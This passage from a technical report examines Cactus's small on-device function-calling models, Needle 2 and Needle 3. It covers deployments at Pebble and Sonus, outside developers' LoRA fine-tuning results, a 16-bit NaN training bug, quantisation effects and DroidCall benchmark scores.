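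The task suits a very small model because there are few built-in actions, mainly reminders, alarms, timers and notes. Open questions go to a separate assistant powered by Anthropic's Claude, which Engadget's *Pebble's founder might be just the right person* reports the wearer can reach by double-clicking before speaking. Pebble's founder, Eric Migicovsky, described notes as everything that isn't a reminder, a timer or an alarm. This gives the app a safe default, which a door lock doesn't have. If the app saves a reminder as a note, the wearer still has the words, but someone could miss a flight if an alarm was never set.

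Migicovsky wrote in a testimonial for the launch page that, because the ring has no screen, the action has to happen every time, with or without a connection, and that Needle's "performance never lets us down". This shows that a company has put the model in a product people can buy and is satisfied with it. The testimonial doesn't give the number of recordings, the share that led to the right action, or a comparison with the model Pebble used before. Needle fails a third of the rows in Mobile Actions, so "never" can't be literally true unless Pebble's task is much easier or its copy of the model is better.

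Pebble's copy of the model may well be better than the one other developers download. Cactus' Hugging Face profile, *Automation Foundation Models For Tiny Devices*, lists an entry called "needle-pebble-ft", and "ft" is a common abbreviation for fine-tuned. If the app uses that version, the testimonial is weak evidence of how well the downloadable model works. The app also runs on a phone, not on the ring, so Pebble's experience doesn't show that Needle 2 works on a microcontroller.

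### Other uses and hands-on reports

A company that handles phone calls has been more cautious. *Sonus Needle Pathway Shadow* describes a fine-tuned version of the first Needle that chooses the next step in a call. It runs in shadow mode, so it makes choices alongside the live system but can't affect the caller. With the full schema, it was right on 41 of 77 test cases (53%), which the developers judged too low to give it control.

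They also tried accepting only its clearest decisions, those with a margin of at least 0.15. That let through 27 of 48 choices of route, and all 27 were right. The threshold worked as intended, though the rest of the system would have to handle the other 21 choices, and 27 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 10%. These are the kind of figures that evmaki had asked Cactus for, though they are not direct evidence about Needle 2's score.

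Developers of other voice products can now load Mroz and Ndubuaku's transcriber, Whistle, alongside Needle 3. An app passes in a recording and gets back the transcript and the tool calls together. Whistle returns an empty transcript if the recording is too quiet, so silence can't trigger an action, though speech from a television still can.

KennyBlanken told Cactus that a Home Assistant plugin would be the way to get Needle 2 widely tested. peaknk, who was paying for a cloud model to control a home through Home Assistant, wanted to try Needle 2.

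The press article *Needle 2 Local AI Packs a 45-Million Parameter LLM Into Just 14MB* (Horsey, 2026) drew on a video by the company Better Stack and reported processing times of up to 40 seconds on the ESP32-S3, a cheaper chip. That is roughly what one would expect given the model's size and the chip's slow memory. The article also gives Needle 2's accuracy on mobile actions as 98.3%, but that figure covers only the choice of functions. The score for whole requests was 63.7%.

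## Fine-tuning tests by outside developers

When commenters found requests that Needle 2 got wrong, Cactus often advised them to fine-tune it. At launch, HenryNdubuaku wrote that every product has its own tool vocabulary and that fine-tuning, which takes minutes to a few hours on a Mac or PC, helps the model reach "frontier-level performance on custom tasks". The commenter electroglyph assumed that a model this small would need fine-tuning. If so, the untuned model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a finished product would work.

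There is little public evidence on whether fine-tuning improves Needle 2. Hugging Face lists about five tuned versions, and only two outside developers, turnercore and THOX, appear to have published scores. One of their models refused almost every request, and the other was no more accurate than the original.

### How a developer adapts the model

A developer starts by writing example requests with the right answers. For the lighting app, one line of the training file could look like this, with the schemas left out:

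`{"query": "bring the den down to 20", "tools": [...], "answers": [{"name": "set_lights", "arguments": {"room": "den", "on": true, "brightness": 20}}], "reasoning": "'den' -> room; 'down to 20' -> on true, brightness 20"}`

The reasoning is optional, but it teaches the model where each value comes from. AIFSM's *Finetuning*, a guide from a renamed copy of Cactus's code, also advises developers to include requests that should get an empty list. About one in eight examples from the built-in generator are of this kind, and without them the tuned model calls a function for every request. The generator can expand a few handwritten examples into a thousand, but it needs paid access to a larger model over the internet, so only the training runs entirely on the developer's computer.

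The training method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to some of them. Suppose that W is a matrix of 512 × 512 weights. LoRA adds two narrow matrices, B with 512 × 16 numbers and A with 16 × 512, and the network uses

W + 2BA

in place of W. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can change all 262,144 weights, although training adjusts only 16,384 numbers. In return, the changes have to be combinations of just 16 patterns. This number is the rank, and the factor of 2 comes from another default setting.

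Needle's training code applies LoRA to five matrices in each of the 27 attention layers. If the model has the same head counts as the models in the July study, this gives about 2 million trainable parameters, or 4% of the model. Fine-tuning doesn't change the engram tables, so it can't add a product's vocabulary to the part of the network designed to hold background knowledge.

After training, the software adds the correction to the original weights and exports a new file at about 2 bits per weight. The tuned model is therefore no larger or slower than the original. The file works only with a matching version of the engine, so the developer may have to export it again after an update.

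Small datasets often get too little training. With 200 examples in batches of 16, the default three passes amount to 39 steps, which AIFSM says barely change the model. AIFSM recommends 10 to 30 passes for a few hundred examples. A dataset of that size can improve the choice of function, but filling in arguments correctly takes thousands of examples. A developer with many functions can try asking the model twice, first to choose a function from the full set and then to fill in its arguments with only that function available.

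The promised training times are realistic. AIFSM gives 0.71 seconds per step on the graphics processor of an Apple M5 Max and 2.90 seconds on its main processor. A run of 500 steps would take about 6 minutes on the graphics processor or 24 minutes on the main processor.

### A tuned model that almost always refused

turnercore already had a model called Needle Point for Automaticity, a private function-calling task, and wanted to see whether Needle 2 could replace it. turnercore trained Needle 2 on 4,900 examples in one pass, with the default rank and learning rate. Both models then answered 1,050 sealed requests, which turnercore hadn't used for training or for choosing any settings.

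Needle 2 got 70.38% of requests exactly right, compared with 96.10% for Needle Point. On requests that required an action, Needle 2 was right only 0.32% of the time.

The percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. A score of 70.38% means 739 right answers. Needle 2 correctly refused every request that needed no call, and 0.32% fits one right answer among the rest. That leaves 738 requests that needed no call and 312 that needed an action. *Needle Point V10*, the model card for a later version of turnercore's model, gives the same split for its own test of 1,050 requests. The other percentages in turnercore's results fill in the table:

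| Result | Tuned Needle 2 | Needle Point |
|---|---|---|
| No call needed, none made | 738 | 738 |
| Action needed, call entirely right | 1 | 271 |
| Action needed, right function but wrong arguments | 4 | 30 |
| Action needed, wrong function | 1 | 7 |
| Action needed, no call made | 306 | 4 |
| Total right | 739 | 1,009 |

A program that always returned an empty list would get 738 right, or 70.29%. The tuned model beat it by one request.

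Two possible causes can be ruled out. The retrieval stage kept the right function among the candidates on all 312 action rows, so the model could have called it. An early version of the engine blocked low-confidence answers, which made tuned models refuse everything, but according to AIFSM this was fixed in version 2.0.1, and turnercore used 2.0.3.

The mix of training examples is a more likely cause. If turnercore's 4,900 rows had the same proportions as the test, about 3,400 of them taught the model to refuse, a much larger share than the one in eight that the generator produces. This is a guess, because turnercore has not published the rows or their proportions. Too little training could also be the cause, since one pass through the rows is only about 300 steps at the default batch size.

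turnercore also didn't run the untuned Needle 2 on these requests. On DroidCall, the untuned model returned no call for more than half the rows, so it may have refused many of turnercore's requests too. The result shows that this tuned copy is useless for its task, but it doesn't show whether tuning made the model worse or just failed to make it better.

Needle Point may be evidence for fine-tuning. *Needle Point V10* lists a public Needle model as its base, and its 109 MB file could hold about 27 million parameters at 32 bits each, close to the first Needle's 26 million. If the version in turnercore's comparison had the same origin, a fine-tuned copy of the older, smaller Needle got 87% of the action requests right. That copy ran at full precision from a file eight times the size of Needle 2's, and turnercore doesn't say how many examples it was trained on.

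### Too few distinct examples

THOX tuned Needle 2 to control its own devices, using a file of 216 example requests. Only 46 of them were distinct, and one appeared 12 times.

The copies spoiled THOX's first test. Developers usually set aside some rows before training and test the model on those. THOX chose these rows at random, so 31 of the 32 test rows also appeared in the training data, and a model could pass by memorising the answers. THOX noticed this, discarded the results and split the file again, keeping all copies of a request in the same set. That left 34 distinct examples for training and 12 for testing.

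In the second test, the tuned model got 7 of the 12 requests entirely right, the same as the original. It chose the right function for 9 requests, compared with 10 for the original. Both models refused the two requests that no function could serve. THOX kept the original model in its release and published the tuned one alongside it.

Training reduced the loss on the test rows from 2.57 after the first pass to 1.92 after the third, which means that the model typically gave the correct tokens almost twice as much probability, but the number of right answers didn't change. The loss was also unusually high. AIFSM says it normally starts near 1.0, because much of a call is brackets and field names that the model can already predict. THOX wrote its own training program, which may have formatted the examples differently from Cactus's or measured the loss in another way.

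With only 12 test requests, each answer changes the score by about 8 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The 34 training examples were also far fewer than the few hundred that AIFSM considers enough to improve the choice of function. THOX concluded that it needed more distinct examples, rather than more passes or a different learning rate. Its result is a reason to be wary of small datasets, but it is weak evidence about how well fine-tuning works with a good dataset.

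### Whether the changes survive 2-bit storage

THOX also checked whether rounding had erased the effect of fine-tuning, a problem specific to heavily compressed models. For example, if fine-tuning lowers a weight from 0.27 to 0.24, both values may round to 0.3 in the exported file. If this happened to nearly every weight, the exported model would behave as if it had never been fine-tuned.

To rule this out, THOX exported the original and tuned models, expanded the stored weights back into ordinary numbers and compared them. About 32% of the weights differed, spread over 135 matrices, the same number that LoRA had trained (five in each of 27 layers). Exporting the same model twice produces identical files, so the differences had to come from the training.

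This shows that the changes survived, but not that they still had the intended effect. THOX scored both models in 32-bit arithmetic, not with the engine that runs the exported file. Nobody seems to have published scores for the same tuned model before and after export.

Cactus trained the original model with rounded weights, but AIFSM describes fine-tuning in 32-bit precision and doesn't mention rounding the weights during training. If the software rounds them only at export, tuned copies lose some of the original's protection against rounding errors. Developers should therefore test the exported file rather than rely on scores from the training program.

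### A fault in the supplied training code

THOX had to write its own training program because the one Cactus supplied failed at the first step. Three ordinary choices combined to cause the failure.

LoRA starts with every number in B set to zero, so that BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. While B is zero, small changes to A have no effect on the output, so A's gradient is exactly zero as well. The training algorithm, AdamW, moves each number by an amount proportional to

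m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual value of ε is 0.00000001.

Cactus's program stored all these values at 16 bits because the published copy of the model uses 16 bits. The smallest positive number in that format is about 0.00000006, so ε was rounded to zero. For every number in A, the program then calculated 0 / (0 + 0), which is undefined and which computers record as NaN ("not a number"). Any calculation that includes a NaN normally gives another NaN, so the whole model soon became unusable.

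THOX fixed the problem by keeping the trainable numbers and the algorithm's averages at 32 bits. The first step for A then gives 0 / (0 + 0.00000001), which is 0, so A stays the same while B moves away from zero. After that, both can learn.

Cactus appears to have since fixed its own code. AIFSM lists the NaN error as solved in newer versions of the package and reports that training now runs at 32-bit precision on all hardware. Another developer has also trained and published a copy of Needle 2 using the supplied commands, which the fault would have made impossible.

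### Fine-tunes that worked better

*Get Name*, by the outside developer Qrzysztof, picks out the first name of the person a text is addressed to. "Give this package to Lucas" should produce "Lucas", while "My brother Carl lives in Boston" should produce no call, because it only mentions Carl. Qrzysztof trained for nine passes over about 1,100 examples, 12% of them with no call. Each run took a few minutes on a single T4 graphics processor through Google's Colab service.

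Qrzysztof reports that the model is good at finding intended names and weak at rejecting the rest, but gives no scores. Training had to stop within a narrow range, after the model began making calls but before it made one for every text. turnercore's training may have stopped outside that range. For stricter rejection, Qrzysztof suggests using no-call examples for at least a quarter of the training data and stopping slightly earlier.

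The tuned model also needs the same system prompt that appeared in every training example, and its answers got worse when one program sent it several texts in a row. Qrzysztof therefore advises starting afresh for each text, which is acceptable for processing documents but awkward for an assistant that has to remember the previous command.

The clearest measured improvement comes from the first Needle. In *Needle Pi Coding Agent*, the developer theabbie tuned it to choose among four functions of a coding assistant called Pi, which read, write and edit files and run commands. After training on 1,420 examples, it got 32 of 40 test requests exactly right, up from 11. Edits improved the most, from 0 to 9 correct out of 10. The untuned model was already fairly good at choosing the function, so most of the gain came from copying paths, commands and text correctly into the arguments.

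Even with 40 test requests, a gain that large can't be due to chance. But the task was unusually favourable. A larger model is supposed to supply the exact command or text, so the tuned Needle only has to choose a function and copy what it is given. The test had 10 requests for each function and none that called for a refusal, so neither of the problems that turnercore and Qrzysztof ran into could have shown up. The training and test examples also came from the same generator.

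Fine-tuning the first Needle doesn't guarantee success either. The phone company's tuned copy chose the right next step in 53% of its test cases. Cactus hasn't published scores for the version it fine-tuned for Pebble.

### No confidence score after tuning

turnercore's tuned model returned no confidence score with any of its answers. This is deliberate. Cactus trained the learned head on the original model's answers, and LoRA doesn't update it. Its estimates could be badly wrong for a model that behaves differently, so the package switches the score off for all tuned models.

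This removes Cactus's mechanism for deciding when to act and when to escalate. HenryNdubuaku recommended fine-tuning to fix low scores, but a developer who does this can no longer see whether the scores would have improved.

An app with a tuned model can still send every request that gets an empty answer to a larger model, but this works only if the tuned model gives empty answers to the right requests. turnercore's copy would have sent on 1,044 of the 1,050 requests, including 738 that needed no action. This method also misses valid calls with wrong arguments, because those calls aren't empty.

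This loss matters less because the original confidence score was unreliable. Shemet found that it didn't separate right calls from wrong ones well enough to authorise actions, and AIFSM reports correct calls in Spanish that had a confidence of 0. A developer who checks permissions and device state in code needs those checks with or without tuning. But the score did catch most of the nonsense input in the launch demo, and a tuned model has to learn to refuse such input from its training examples.

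### Needle 3 on DroidCall

Cactus published no scores from before and after fine-tuning when it released Needle 2, but it did for Needle 3, using DroidCall. It reports that fine-tuning raised every version's score by 18 to 36 percentage points. After one pass through the training data, the versions with four or more layers (29 million parameters and up) scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, a far larger model.

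Gains of this size are plausible, given how much FunctionGemma and *Thimble* benefited from training on the functions in the phone tests. But Cactus's conditions differed in several ways from those of turnercore and THOX.

Most importantly, Cactus forced the model to make a call for every DroidCall row, both before and after tuning. Nearly all of turnercore's errors were missing calls, which can't occur when calls are forced. Forcing calls would not have fixed turnercore's model, though, because it would have turned all 738 correct refusals into unwanted actions. The DroidCall result is therefore most relevant to apps where the input is already known to be a command, for example because the user pressed a button first.

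Cactus also used its own commercial platform, which offers the company's datasets, its 2-bit quantisation and what it calls "full-depth" fine-tuning. The free package offers LoRA and a 4-bit file. Cactus doesn't report how much of the gain developers could expect with the free package, or whether the commercial platform retrains the confidence head.

The win over DeepSeek V4 Flash overstates the tuned model's advantage, because exact-match scoring rewards following the answer key's conventions, such as when to include an optional argument. A model tuned on DroidCall's training rows learns those conventions, while DeepSeek has to guess them. Worked examples in the prompt nearly doubled Llama3.2-1B's DroidCall score, so part of DeepSeek's deficit may come from unfamiliarity with the format. A tuned Needle 3 can still be the better choice for an app with the same functions, since it runs offline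 and has learned the app's format.
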